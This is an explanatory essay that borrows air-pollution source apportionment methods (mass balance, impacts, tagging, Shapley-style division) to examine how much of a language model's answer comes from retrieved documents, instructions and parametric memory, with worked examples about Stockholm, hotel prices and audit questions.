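# Apportioning a language model's output among retrieved context, instructions and parametric memory

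## Language model outputs, their sources, and source apportionment

Source apportionment means estimating how much each source adds to a measured mixture. Air-pollution scientists developed it to estimate how much of the particle pollution in a city's air comes from traffic, industry, wood smoke and other sources. A language model's answer is also a mixture, at least loosely, because it can draw on documents in the prompt, on instructions, and on knowledge stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output.

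For example, a customer asks a travel company's assistant, which runs on a language model, for the capital of Sweden. The company's software adds instructions before the question to answer briefly and cite a document. A search step adds five documents, two of which state that Stockholm became the official capital in 1634. The model answers "Stockholm" and cites the second document. An auditor then asks where the answer came from. The cited document contains it, but so does another one. The fact must also have appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model would very likely have given the same answer with no documents at all. The instructions explain why the answer is one word with a citation, but they have little to do with why that word is "Stockholm".

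### What goes into an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through an example for the words "So long and thanks for", using a vocabulary of only four tokens. The network first produces a raw score for each: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it.

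The text before the model's output includes much that the customer never typed. The company's standing text is a system prompt, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the first instruction to the model, setting its task or role, which the software silently adds before the user's words. It can be long; the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had 1,700 words. Operators may also add demonstrations, which are worked examples of a question with its answer. Demonstrations seem to convey the task and the format more than the facts, since even ones with wrong answers can improve a model's performance. System prompts and demonstrations together make up the instructions. An instruction's force depends on its authority as well as its wording. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives each instruction an authority level, and the model is supposed to follow the one with the higher level when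 two conflict.

The five documents arrive by retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software ranks the texts in a collection by relevance to the question and pastes the top few into the prompt, and the model generates its answer from the whole prompt. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give three reasons for using RAG: a model answering unaided sometimes makes facts up, it has no access to private records, and its knowledge stops at the date of its training. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who connected a trained model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. They called the index non-parametric memory and the knowledge stored in the model's weights parametric memory, because weights are also called parameters.

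A language model acquires parametric memory as a by-product of learning to predict text. During training, it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after each batch to reduce its errors. A model that has to complete "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" predicts more accurately if its weights encode that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. Such facts seem to be stored in particular layers of the network, but there is no list of them for an auditor to consult. Prompting does not change the weights.

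Retrieved text and parametric memory can both influence the same word of an output. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, asked ATLAS, an older retrieval-augmented model, for the capital of Sweden and varied the text supplied with the question. When the text stated that Milan became the official capital of Sweden in 1634, the model answered "Milan" with probability 0.95. When the text instead made Milan the capital of Italy, the model answered "Stockholm" with probability 0.64. That text never mentions Stockholm, so the word must have come from memory. When the text correctly named Stockholm as the capital of Sweden, the probability of "Stockholm" was 0.84. An auditor faces this last case, and the probability alone doesn't show whether the answer came from the text or from memory.

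The customer's question also causes the answer, but an auditor usually holds it fixed because without it there is no answer to apportion. Other inputs are harder to set aside. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts the outputs of tools, such as a calculator or a database, as external context alongside retrieved documents, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) includes earlier turns of the conversation. Many models also write out reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. That reasoning draws on documents, instructions and memory, and then becomes an input to the answer. It may also change how much each source contributes. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) reports that reasoning models used the supplied context less than any other models in its tests.

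Chance also affects the output, because most software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, often after sharpening them with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the textbook example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, so about two draws in five still produce a different word. An audit that ignores any of these other sources will mistakenly attribute that source's effect to documents, instructions or memory.

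### The receptor balance

Kleeman (2003), in *Review of Source Apportionment Techniques for Airborne Particulate Matter*, defines source apportionment as any method that quantifies what different sources contribute to particle concentrations at a receptor, the place where the instrument stands. A pump draws a known volume of air through a filter. A laboratory then weighs the particles caught and measures their chemical species, including metals such as lead and iron, ions such as sulfate, and various carbon compounds. Sometimes a single species is enough to identify a source. Levoglucosan, for instance, comes from burning wood. But Kleeman found such unique tracers for only eight general categories of source, among them tobacco smoke and the cooking of shellfish. Most sources can be identified only by their source profile, the characteristic proportions in which they emit many species. A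 receptor model estimates how much each source contributed to the measured mixture, without simulating wind or weather.

The calculation rests on one equation for each species *i*:

x_i = Σ_j f_ij s_j + e_i

Here x_i is the measured concentration of species *i*, s_j is the concentration of particles from source *j*, f_ij is the fraction of those particles that consists of species *i*, and e_i is the part of x_i that the model does not explain. A source's profile is its set of f values across all species.

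Suppose a filter hangs between a road where cars burn leaded petrol and a steel mill. The numbers are invented.

| Species | Fraction in traffic particles | Fraction in mill particles | Measured in air (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| Iron | 0.02 | 0.30 | 6.2 |

Let T be the concentration of particles from traffic and M the concentration from the mill. The lead row gives 0.10T + 0.01M = 1.2, and the iron row gives 0.02T + 0.30M = 6.2. Multiplying the first equation by 30 gives 3T + 0.30M = 36, and subtracting the second leaves 2.98T = 29.8. So T is 10 µg/m³, and substituting that into the lead equation gives an M of 20 µg/m³.

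Traffic therefore accounts for a third of the particle mass from these two sources, but for 1.0 of the 1.2 µg of lead, or 83%. Both figures are correct, so "traffic's share" is ambiguous unless the quantity being divided is specified. The example also shows why profiles are useful. An analyst who treated lead as a tracer of traffic alone would divide 1.2 by 0.10 and estimate traffic's contribution at 12 µg, which is a fifth too high because the mill also emits a little lead.

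With two species and two unknowns, the equations make no allowance for error. In practice, researchers measure more species than there are sources and look for the source amounts that keep the errors small. They also require the solution to be physically possible. In *A Guide to Positive Matrix Factorization*, Hopke requires, among other things, that no source emit a negative mass and that the sources' contributions to an element never add up to more than its measured total.

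Statistical methods for apportioning air pollution among its sources slightly preceded the chemical mass balance, according to *Application of receptor modeling methods* (Hopke and Cohen, 2011). In 1967 Blifford and Meeker searched air samples from 30 American cities for elements that rose and fell together, but could extract little from 13 elements and a great variety of emitters. Two groups independently proposed a mass balance with known sources in 1971 and 1972, and Friedlander fitted one by least squares in 1973. The statistical approach returned in 1976, when Hopke's group used 90 samples from Boston to identify soil, sea salt, oil-fired power plants, motor vehicles and refuse incineration, plus a source of manganese and selenium that they could not name. The term "receptor model" dates from the late 1970s. Positive matrix factorization, which estimates source profiles and amounts together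 when both are unknown, dates to papers that Paatero and Tapper published in 1993 and 1994, according to Hopke's guide. It is now among the most widely used receptor models. *Unraveling the Different Drivers of PM2.5 Mass and Oxidative Potential*, a study of two sites in southern Italy, applied it to 38 species in 300 samples and resolved ten sources.

### How far the analogy holds

Carrying this balance over to language models is an analogy and not an established practice. The shape of the problem carries over exactly: there is one observed mixture, there are several candidate sources, and someone needs shares. The auditor even has an advantage. Nobody can switch off a city's traffic for an afternoon to see what the filter catches, but whoever runs the assistant can delete the five documents and ask again. This yields the no-context baseline, the model's output distribution for the same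 question with the retrieved documents removed. (The resulting change is the documents' impact, which need not equal their contribution, the part of the output traced to them.)

It is doubtful that the equality in the mass balance carries over to a language model. Hopke calls conservation of mass the fundamental principle of the method. A microgram of lead that leaves an exhaust pipe and reaches the filter is still a microgram, and it came only from that pipe. Nothing in a language model is obviously conserved in this way. Token probabilities sum to one across the candidate tokens, not across the sources.

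The effects of two sources on an answer's probability may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose "Stockholm" and one rival answer each have a probability of 0.50, and the documents and memory would each add 1 to the raw score of "Stockholm". Softmax turns a lead of 1 into a probability of 0.73 and a lead of 2 into 0.88. Each source alone therefore adds 0.23 to the probability, but the two together add 0.38, less than the 0.46 their separate effects sum to. The effects on the raw score do add up in this example, so the result depends on which of the two quantities the auditor divides. In a real network, even the effects on the raw score may not add up.

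Source profiles raise a second doubt. The natural counterpart of a profile is the output distribution that one source alone would produce. Running the model without context comes fairly close to this for parametric memory. No run can isolate the retrieved documents, because the model has to read them using the same weights that store its memory.

Air chemistry has its own version of this trouble. Sulfate and nitrate particles often form in the air, out of gases, and Hopke and Cohen concede that none of the standard receptor models can definitely assign them to a source. Suppose the customer asks next how long Stockholm has been the capital, and the assistant answers "392 years". The starting year came from a document, today's date perhaps from the system prompt, and the ability to subtract from the weights. The number 392 stood in none of them. I̶t̶ ̶

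appears only when they are present together.

### Who wants the shares

A citation can be right about support, which is whether the document agrees with the claim, but wrong about provenance, which is what produced the claim. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact throughout the retrieved passages with a false variant and asked six small open models the same question again. A model that repeated the original fact must have taken it from memory. This happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide, depending on the model. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims taken from memory still carried a citation. Documents can also influence an answer without being cited, and *ProvenAI* (2026) describes answers where this happened even though the citations passed a check.

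A company running an assistant needs to know which source produced an error because each source requires a different repair. The company can replace a document, rewrite the system prompt, or retrain or change the model. If it corrects an outdated document but the model has been answering from memory, the assistant will keep giving the old answer while citing the corrected page. Pang and colleagues list this sort of diagnosis among the main uses of tracing outputs, together with accountability and fair compensation.

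According to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, Google has been running a pilot that pays publishers for how much their content contributes to its AI answers. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that the company has been quietly expanding the scheme. How to measure that value is still an open question, as Pachal (2026) points out in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*. A music platform can count plays, but *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that it is much harder to establish when an answer has used a given web page. Proposals such as *MaxShapley* (2025) score each retrieved document's contribution to an answer. These scores determine how to split a payment among publishers, but not how much of the answer the documents supplied.

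*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) observes that a document's worth depends partly on how unusual its information is among the other retrieved documents. In the Stockholm case, two documents contain the same fact, so either can supply it if the other is removed, and the model probably answers from memory if both are. Trinh and colleagues describe the same effect in existing attribution methods, where a document that fully supports the answer can score close to zero because the model's weights already contain its information. A publisher paid by that measure would earn almost nothing for a page that the assistant cited.

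## Choosing what a share means

A measure under which a publisher earns almost nothing for a cited page is accurate in one sense, since deleting the page barely changes the answer. The publisher can object that the model may well have copied "Stockholm" from that page. The measure and the objection can both be right, because "share" can mean several quantities, which agree only when the sources combine linearly.

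Clappier, Belis and colleagues (2017), in *Source apportionment and sensitivity analysis*, spell out what linear means for a pollutant whose concentration C depends on the emissions E₁, E₂ and E₃ of three sources:

C = C₀ + P₁E₁ + P₂E₂ + P₃E₃

C₀ is the concentration with all three sources switched off. Each P is a constant, the amount of pollutant that one unit of that source's emissions adds. Removing source 1 lowers C by P₁E₁ regardless of how much the other two emit, and halving it lowers C by half as much. The reductions from removing each source add up to C − C₀. Tracing every microgram back to its origin would give the same three numbers. The particles from the road and the steel mill behave like this, so closing the road would remove exactly the 10 µg that the mass balance assigned to traffic. When sources interact, removing a source, scaling up from a partial cut and tracing the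 pollutant give different numbers, and an auditor has to decide which one to report.

### Contribution, impact and increment

*Source apportionment to support air quality planning* (Thunis, Clappier and colleagues, 2019) compares three quantities that planners use as a source's share. One is the contribution, which is the mass of the pollutant that came from the source. Receptor models estimate contributions from measurements. Atmospheric simulations estimate them by tagging, which labels each source's emissions and follows the labels through the chemical reactions.

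An impact is the change in concentration from removing or reducing a source. A modeller runs the simulation with and without the source, then subtracts one result from the other. If the second run cuts the source by only 20%, the modeller multiplies the change by five to express it as a full removal. An increment is the difference in concentration between a place the source affects and one it doesn't, such as a city and the nearby countryside.

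Thunis and colleagues argue that a share should meet three criteria to be useful for planning. It should be dynamic, meaning that it reflects how the concentration responds when emissions change. It should be unambiguous, meaning that each figure relates to one source or one group of sources. It should also be additive, meaning that the figures for separate sources sum to the figure for all of them at once. With linear sources, contributions and impacts meet all three criteria.

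Their main example is ammonium nitrate, a kind of particle that forms in the air from two gases. A city emits 10 moles of nitrogen dioxide, and the surrounding region emits 10 moles of ammonia. (A mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules.) The wind carries 2 moles of the nitrogen dioxide out of the city and 3 moles of the ammonia into it, so 8 moles of nitrogen dioxide meet 3 moles of ammonia in the city's air. Each unit of ammonium nitrate uses one molecule of each gas, so the ammonia runs out after 3 moles of ammonium nitrate have formed, and 5 moles of nitrogen dioxide are left over.

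Removing all the nitrogen dioxide removes all the particles, so its impact is 100%. Removing all the ammonia does the same, so its impact is also 100%, and the two sum to 200%. Smaller cuts give other figures:

| Cut in the gas | Particles left after cutting nitrogen dioxide (mol) | Impact of nitrogen dioxide, scaled to full removal | Impact of ammonia, scaled to full removal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
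| 25% | 3.0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 3.0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 58% | 100% | 158% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 200% |

Ammonia is the scarce ingredient, so any cut in it has a proportional effect. Cutting nitrogen dioxide has no effect until less than 3 of the 8 moles remain, a cut of more than 62.5%.

To calculate the contributions, the modeller divides the particles by mass. The nitrate in a mole of ammonium nitrate weighs 62 grams and comes from the city's nitrogen dioxide. The ammonium weighs 18 grams and comes from the region's ammonia. The city's contribution is therefore 62/80, or 77.5%, and the region's is 22.5%. The contributions always sum to 100%, but they depend on the choice to divide by mass, since counting moles would give each source half.

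The increment requires a second measuring site. In the countryside, the 2 moles of nitrogen dioxide that blew out of the city mix with 7 moles of ammonia and form 2 moles of particles. The city has 3 moles of particles, so its increment is (3 − 2)/3, or 33%, and the remaining 67% is attributed to the region. But the countryside's particles could not have formed without the city's nitrogen dioxide. An increment matches the impact of removing the city only if the city's emissions never reach the rural site and both sites would be equally polluted without the city. The first condition fails in this example and often fails in practice. Thunis and colleagues cite earlier work in which increments understated the impact of medium and large European cities by 30% to 50%.

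So the city's share of the same 3 moles is 0%, 33%, 77.5% or 100%, depending on the method, and none of these figures contains a measurement error. A planner who saw only the 77.5% might halve the city's traffic and find the air no cleaner, while halving the ammonia would have halved the particles. Full-removal impacts and contributions each meet two of the three criteria. Both are unambiguous, but the impacts are not additive and the contributions are not dynamic. Increments add up only because the region is assigned the remainder, and they mix the two sources. The impacts of cuts below 62.5% meet all three criteria, with shares of 0% for the city and 100% for the other source, but they hold only for cuts that small.

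### Totals of 200% and 0%

Language models can produce similar totals. Suppose a retrieved document lists a hotel room at 200 euros, and the travel company's system prompt tells the assistant to add a 12% booking fee. The assistant quotes 224 euros. Without the document it has no price to quote, and without the instruction it quotes 200. If the auditor scores an output 1 when it quotes 224 and 0 otherwise, the document and the instruction each have an impact of 100%, which adds up to 200%. Content that appears only when two sources are present together is called synergy.

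A question about the capital of Sweden gives the opposite result. Deleting the documents doesn't change the answer, "Stockholm", because it is also stored in the model's weights. If someone could erase only that fact from the weights, the answer would still survive because the model could take it from the documents. Each source therefore has an impact of 0%, although removing both would remove the answer. This is redundancy, in which either source could supply the content alone.

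Neither total is an error. Each impact correctly answers what would happen if one source went and the other stayed, and nothing requires the answers to two such questions to sum to 100%. In the hotel case, both impacts count the loss of the same figure. In the Stockholm case, neither counts a loss that happens only when both sources go. Clappier and colleagues make up the difference with an interaction term:

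total change = impact of A + impact of B + interaction

For the hotel this reads 100% = 100% + 100% − 100%, and for Stockholm it reads 100% = 0% + 0% + 100%. The interaction is a joint effect of both sources, and no further measurement will show how to divide it between them. An auditor who wants shares that sum to 100% has to choose a rule for dividing it. A rule based on how many euros each source contributes to the hotel price would give the document 200/224, or 89%, and the instruction 11%. A rule that counts necessary sources would give each of them half. The choice between these rules is no less arbitrary than the choice between grams and moles. Shapley values, which average a source's effect over every order of adding the sources, are one widely used rule.

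Impacts also depend on the starting point. The figures so far come from removing one source from a full set. If an auditor instead started with nothing and added one source, the scores in the two cases would swap. The hotel's document and instruction would each score 0%, while the documents and memory would each score 100% for "Stockholm". Clappier and colleagues show how large the difference can be with a simulated town where homes, farms and factories together produce 300 units of particles. Farms emit only ammonia, which forms no particles by itself, so adding farms to clean air produces 0 units, but removing them from the full mixture takes away 100. Tagging assigns them 24.9. Across all three sectors, the single additions sum to 200, the single removals to 400, and the tagged contributions to 300. The effect of cutting any one sector is exactly proportional to the size of the cut, so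 an analyst who checked only for proportionality would wrongly conclude that the sources were linear.

Redundancy and synergy can also occur together. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) separates the effects of individual words on a language model's sentiment ratings. In "horribly bad", the two words were strongly redundant, since either one signals a negative opinion. In "really bad", nearly all of the effect was unique to "bad". "Not bad" showed strong synergy but also some redundancy, because the model associated "not" and "bad" each with negative sentiment. The experiment varied words within one input, which is much easier than varying a model's memory.

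When both effects are present they can cancel, and a total of 100% can then be misleading. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) defines the pieces exactly. The information that two sources X and Y jointly carry about a target A splits into four parts, none of them negative:

I(A; X, Y) = unique to X + unique to Y + redundant + synergistic

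In an example given there, X alone holds one bit of the target (the answer to one yes-or-no question), both sources hold a second bit, and a third is available only by combining them. Removing X loses two bits, the first and third, while removing Y loses only the third. These losses sum to the three bits available, even though the sources overlap on one bit and depend on each other for another. Impacts that sum to 100% are therefore consistent with linear sources but do not prove that the sources are linear.

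### The dispute over tagging

Atmospheric scientists have argued for years about whether contributions or impacts should guide policy. Tagging gives every source's contribution in one simulation. Calculating impacts requires a new simulation for each source, and separating all the interactions among *n* sources takes 2ⁿ simulations, as Shu, Napelenok and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparison of ozone formation attribution techniques in the northeastern United States*. For the 11 categories of emissions in their study, that would be 2,048 simulations.

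The critics object that contributions cannot predict the effect of cuts. In *Source apportionment to support air quality management practices*, Thunis, Clappier and Pirovano (2020) attribute this to indirect effects. The label on ammonia tracks only the ammonium in the particles, although the supply of ammonia also determines how much nitrate can form. They advise European authorities to base their plans on the impacts of moderate cuts whenever pollutants react with each other. They also warn that readers of a pie chart may assume that halving a source with a 30% slice will lower pollution by 15%.

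Thunis and colleagues tested this on realistic data by simulating the air of the Po Valley in northern Italy for the whole of 2010. They calculated contributions and impacts with the same model, so any gap between them came from the definitions. For agriculture, the main source of ammonia, the impact was up to three times the contribution. For transport and industry, the two agreed quite well over the year but differed considerably on individual days. Belis, Pirovano and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of source apportionment approaches and analysis of non-linearity*, simulated emission cuts of several sizes in the same valley. The impact of removing agricultural emissions entirely was more than twice agriculture's contribution in most places, while for industry and transport the impact and contribution nearly matched at every size of cut.

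They concluded that the two methods often give comparable annual averages. A presentation to FAIRMODE (2021), a European forum on air-quality modelling, reported instead that the results differ in most cases. Both statements fit the evidence, because whether the methods agree depends on the source, the averaging period and the depth of the cut.

Defenders of tagging accept that impacts are the right tool for predicting the effect of a cut in emissions. Mertens, Grewe and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the contribution of land transport and shipping emissions to tropospheric ozone*, argue that contributions instead measure how much of the ozone now in the air is due to each source, which matters for assigning responsibility for its warming effect. In their simulations, the two methods' results for land transport in Europe differed by up to a factor of four.

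Grewe et al. (2010), in *Attribution of species to emissions*, explain the gap between impact and contribution with a graph of the pollutant against a source's emissions. The slope of the curve at today's emissions gives the impact of a small cut, and a straight line from the origin to today's point gives the contribution. The two match if the graph is a straight line through the origin. In the ammonium nitrate example, the curve for nitrogen dioxide is flat at 8 moles, so its slope is zero, but the line from the origin still rises to 3 moles of particles.

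In a published comment on the paper by Clappier's group, Grewe and Mertens (2017), *Inclusion of global studies may strengthen the paper*, raise a harder problem for impacts. Where a pollutant has stopped responding to a source, a first cut may change nothing but make a second cut effective. Suppose one law removes 5 of the city's 8 moles of nitrogen dioxide and a later law removes the other 3. The first has no impact and the second eliminates every particle. In the reverse order, the law that removes 5 moles would get all the credit. An auditor has the same problem when deleting, one after the other, two documents that state the same fact, if the model does not know the fact. Whichever document is deleted last appears to be responsible for the whole answer.

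Cutting one source can have a small overall effect because other sources compensate. In *Understanding the effect of international ship NOx emissions on surface O3 concentration*, Nalam, Mertens and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the ozone over land is due to nitrogen oxides from ships. One tagging rule gave about 10%, another gave 7.7%, and cutting the emissions gave an impact of about 2.3%. Each method ran in a different atmospheric model, which may account for some of the spread. But when they combined tagging with a 15% cut, the ozone labelled as coming from ships fell 2.5 to 5 times as much as total ozone, because other sources made up part of the loss. A language model compensates in much the same way when it answers from memory after an auditor deletes a document.

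Impact can thus be larger or smaller than contribution. Ammonia in the Po Valley has a larger impact because other ingredients depend on it, as with the document that gives the hotel price. Ships have a smaller impact because other sources compensate for their absence, as with the documents about Stockholm.

The defenders are right that contributions answer a legitimate question, but that question has more than one answer. The US Environmental Protection Agency's simulation software, described by Shu and colleagues, offers five rules for labelling the product of a reaction. When nitric oxide from a car reacts with a compound from a tree, one rule divides the product equally between car and tree, another assigns all of it to the car, and a third assigns all of it to the tree. A rival program can shift responsibility from natural sources to human ones, which governments can regulate. A contribution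 therefore has no definite meaning until its author states the rule. Stating the rule matters even more for language models, because they have no conserved atoms to follow.

### What the auditor has to write down

After choosing between contribution and impact, the auditor must also specify which piece of the output to divide. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this piece the attributable unit and defines it by the question, the answer, and the positions where the piece begins and ends. It can be a token, a claim or the whole answer, and the choice can reverse the result. If the travel company's instructions require a forty-word disclaimer after every answer, the instructions account for most of the tokens but none of the facts. Averages over many answers can also mislead. If half of a sample consists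 of cases like the hotel price and half of cases like Stockholm, the impacts sum to 100% on average but not in any single case.

The definition of a share must also specify how finely the sources are divided. Some methods score each token of the retrieved text, and others score each sentence. To compare them, *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) had to combine token scores into sentence scores.

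The shares also depend on the choice of score. Suppose one document raises the probability of an answer from 0.60 to 0.90, and another raises the probability of a different answer from 0.001 to 0.01. Measured in probability, the first document has by far the larger effect, 0.30 against 0.009. Measured in log-probability, the second has the larger effect, 2.30 against 0.41. If the software always gives the most probable answer and the auditor scores only whether that answer is correct, both documents probably have no effect, since the first answer was already the most probable and the second is still very unlikely. Log-probability is convenient because the values for the tokens sum to the value for the whole answer, but correctness is closer to what a customer notices.

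Other scores discard the direction of the change. *Attributing Response to Context* uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This divergence is never negative, so a document that made the answer less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely.

Any score based on probabilities can also mistake a change in wording for a change in meaning. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a source changes the answer to "3,475,000 meters", the original wording may have become much less probable, but the claim is the same. If the answer becomes "At least 3,000 kilometers", the original claim is lost. They propose scoring whether the new answer still implies the old claim, which would count only the second change as an effect of the source.

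An audit also has to state whether it measures support or provenance. Worledge and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that back up a claim, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that influenced the model to produce it. The same documents would corroborate an answer whichever model gave it, but contribution depends on the model. They measure contribution by asking what would change if a source were missing, so it is an impact by the definitions above. They define it for training data, so applying it to documents in the prompt extends their definition.

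Even a well-measured impact is a poor guide to provenance. Abbas and colleagues tested how well deleting passages identifies which claims their six models drew from the passages and which from memory. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Deleting a single passage scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model, and deleting all the passages scored between 0.62 and 0.75. They attribute these results to deletion withdrawing support from every possible answer at once. They avoid this problem by substituting false variants, which makes the model choose between the document's version and its own.

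Finally, the influence of a text differs from the influence of the knowledge it carries. When two documents state that Stockholm is the capital, deleting one tests whether the answer needed that document, while deleting both tests whether it needed the fact from any document. The difference will often matter because retrieved texts tend to repeat each other. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 196 questions from a benchmark that supplies 15 candidate passages with each question. For 102 of the questions, at least two passages supported the same fact. A publisher negotiating a payment will care about the influence of its own text, while a company deciding whether it needs a search step will care about the influence of the knowledge.

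The table matches common audit questions to the quantities that answer them.

| Audit question | Quantity to report | Do the figures sum to 100%? |
|---|---|---|
| Would the answer change if we deleted this document? | Impact of the text | Only if the sources do not interact |
| Would it change if no retrieved document stated this fact? | Impact of the knowledge, with every copy removed | Only if the sources do not interact |
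| What could this source supply by itself? | Change from adding the source to an otherwise empty prompt | Only if the sources do not interact |
| How should we divide a payment or the responsibility for an error? | Contribution, with the rule for dividing interactions | Yes, because the rule ensures it |
| Does the cited document back up the claim? | Support (corroborative attribution) | No, since several documents can each support a claim fully |
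| Did the model take this claim from the documents or from memory? | Provenance, tested by counterfactual substitution | Yes, as proportions of the claims that the test can decide |
| In existing logs, how do answers with retrieved documents differ from answers without them? | Increment, which matches an impact only if the two sets of questions are comparable | Yes, because the remainder goes to everything else |

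## Known source profiles and the mixing assumptions

Chemical mass balance is the receptor model to use when the source profiles are already known and only the amounts are needed. In the leaded-petrol example, it assigned 10 µg to the road and 20 µg to the steel mill. The method relies on six assumptions about how sources mix. Watson (2004) lists them in *Protocol for Applying and Validating the CMB Model for PM2.5 and VOC* and concedes that real air never fully meets them. An auditor who wants to use the same arithmetic on a language model has to find out how badly that model violates each assumption.

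### Fitting one air sample

The analyst needs the measured concentrations from one sample, a profile for each candidate source, and an uncertainty for each of these numbers. Profiles come from tests on exhaust pipes, chimneys and road dust, or from published libraries of such tests. According to *Chemical Mass Balance (CMB) Model*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the agency has approved many state air-quality plans that include source apportionment. The EPA also distributes software for the calculation. An early version, run on data from Portland, Oregon, was the first to identify home wood burning as a major source of particles in an American city.

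With more species than sources, no set of amounts will match every measurement exactly. The software therefore looks for the amounts s_j that make this sum as small as possible:

χ² = Σ_i (x_i − Σ_j f_ij s_j)² / (σ²(x_i) + Σ_j σ²(f_ij) s_j²)

The symbols x, f and s have the same meanings as in the receptor balance, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in each number. The numerator is the squared difference between the measured concentration of a species and the one predicted from the profiles. The denominator is the effective variance, which combines the measurement error with the error from the uncertain profiles. A species gets little weight if the laboratory measured it badly or if the sources emit it erratically.

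Suppose the laboratory measures 1.2 µg of lead with an error of 0.06 µg, and lead makes up 0.10 of traffic particles, give or take 0.02. With 10 µg of traffic particles in the air, the uncertain profile adds an error of 0.20 µg, more than three times the laboratory's. The combined error, the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, is 0.21 µg. The older least-squares fit that Friedlander introduced used only the laboratory error of 0.06 µg, which gave lead far too much influence.

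The effective variance depends on the amounts being estimated, so the software solves for them iteratively. According to Coulter (2004), in *EPA-CMB8.2 Users Manual*, the software sets every amount to zero, computes the variances, solves for the amounts, and uses those amounts to compute new variances. It stops when no amount changes by more than 1% between rounds. Watson, Zhu and colleagues (2002), in *Receptor modeling application framework for particle source apportionment*, explain that most analysts use the effective-variance version because it accounts for the precision of all the input data and carries the errors through to the result. Each source's amount therefore comes with a standard error.

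The software also reports how well the fit reproduces the sample. The targets below come from Watson's protocol and Coulter's manual.

| Diagnostic | Definition | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced chi-square | The minimised sum, divided by the number of species minus the number of sources | Below 4; below 1 is a very good fit |
| R-square | Fraction of the variance in the measured concentrations that the fit accounts for | 0.8 to 1.0 |
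| Percent mass | Sum of the source amounts, as a percentage of the measured mass | 80% to 120% |
| t-statistic | A source's amount divided by its standard error | Above 2 |
| Residual ratio | Calculated minus measured concentration of a species, divided by the uncertainty of that difference | Between −2 and 2 |

Watson warns that a percent mass near 100% can mislead, because a poor fit can also produce that value. Even a good fit can leave much of the mass untraced to any emitter. Coulter reports a fit for a sample from Fresno, California, that contained 50.3 µg/m³ of particles. The fit used 20 species and seven sources, and it passed the overall checks with a reduced chi-square of 1.06, an R-square of 0.96 and a percent mass of 83%. Of the 50.3 µg/m³, it assigned 7.4 to motor vehicles, 3.5 to wood smoke and 1.2 to road dust. It assigned 0.20 to an oil boiler, with a standard error of 0.13,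 so the boiler may have contributed nothing. The other three sources in the fit were ammonium nitrate, ammonium sulfate and sodium nitrate, which together made up 59% of the measured mass. These compounds form largely in the air, so the fit estimates their amounts but does not identify their emitters.

### From mass to probability

For a language model, the possible answers replace the chemical species, and their observed probabilities replace the measured concentrations. Each source has a weight instead of an amount in micrograms.

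Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant whether a certain hotel accepts dogs, and the retrieved documents indicate that it does. With the documents removed, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.20. This no-context baseline serves as memory's profile, p_memory. The auditor can't measure the documents' profile, p_context, directly, but can approximate it by giving the hotel an invented name in both the question and the documents, so that the model has no stored facts about that hotel. The approximation is imperfect because the model still has general knowledge about hotels and dogs. Suppose the probability of "yes" with the invented name is 0.90. With the real name and the documents in place, it is 0.70.

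Linear mixing treats the observed probability as a weighted average of the two profiles:

p = w p_context + (1 − w) p_memory

Memory alone gives 0.20, the documents alone would give 0.90, and the observed value is 0.70. The documents' weight, w, is therefore (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 0.71.

Log-linear mixing multiplies the profiles instead of adding them:

p ∝ p_context^w × p_memory^(1−w)

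The symbol ∝ means that the auditor computes the right-hand side for every possible answer and then rescales the results to sum to one. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as averaging log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The log-odds are 2.20 for the documents, −1.39 for memory and 0.85 for the observation. So w is (0.85 + 1.39)/(2.20 + 1.39), or 0.62.

The two weights differ in meaning as well as in size. A model that mixed linearly would behave as if it picked one source at random for each answer, choosing the documents 71% of the time and memory the rest, so the weight would be a share of the answers. In a log-linear mixture, both sources affect every answer, and 0.62 is the documents' relative weight in the log-odds, which does not correspond to a countable share of anything. Both equations reproduce the observed 0.70 exactly, so this one observation is not enough to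 tell which is right, or whether either is.

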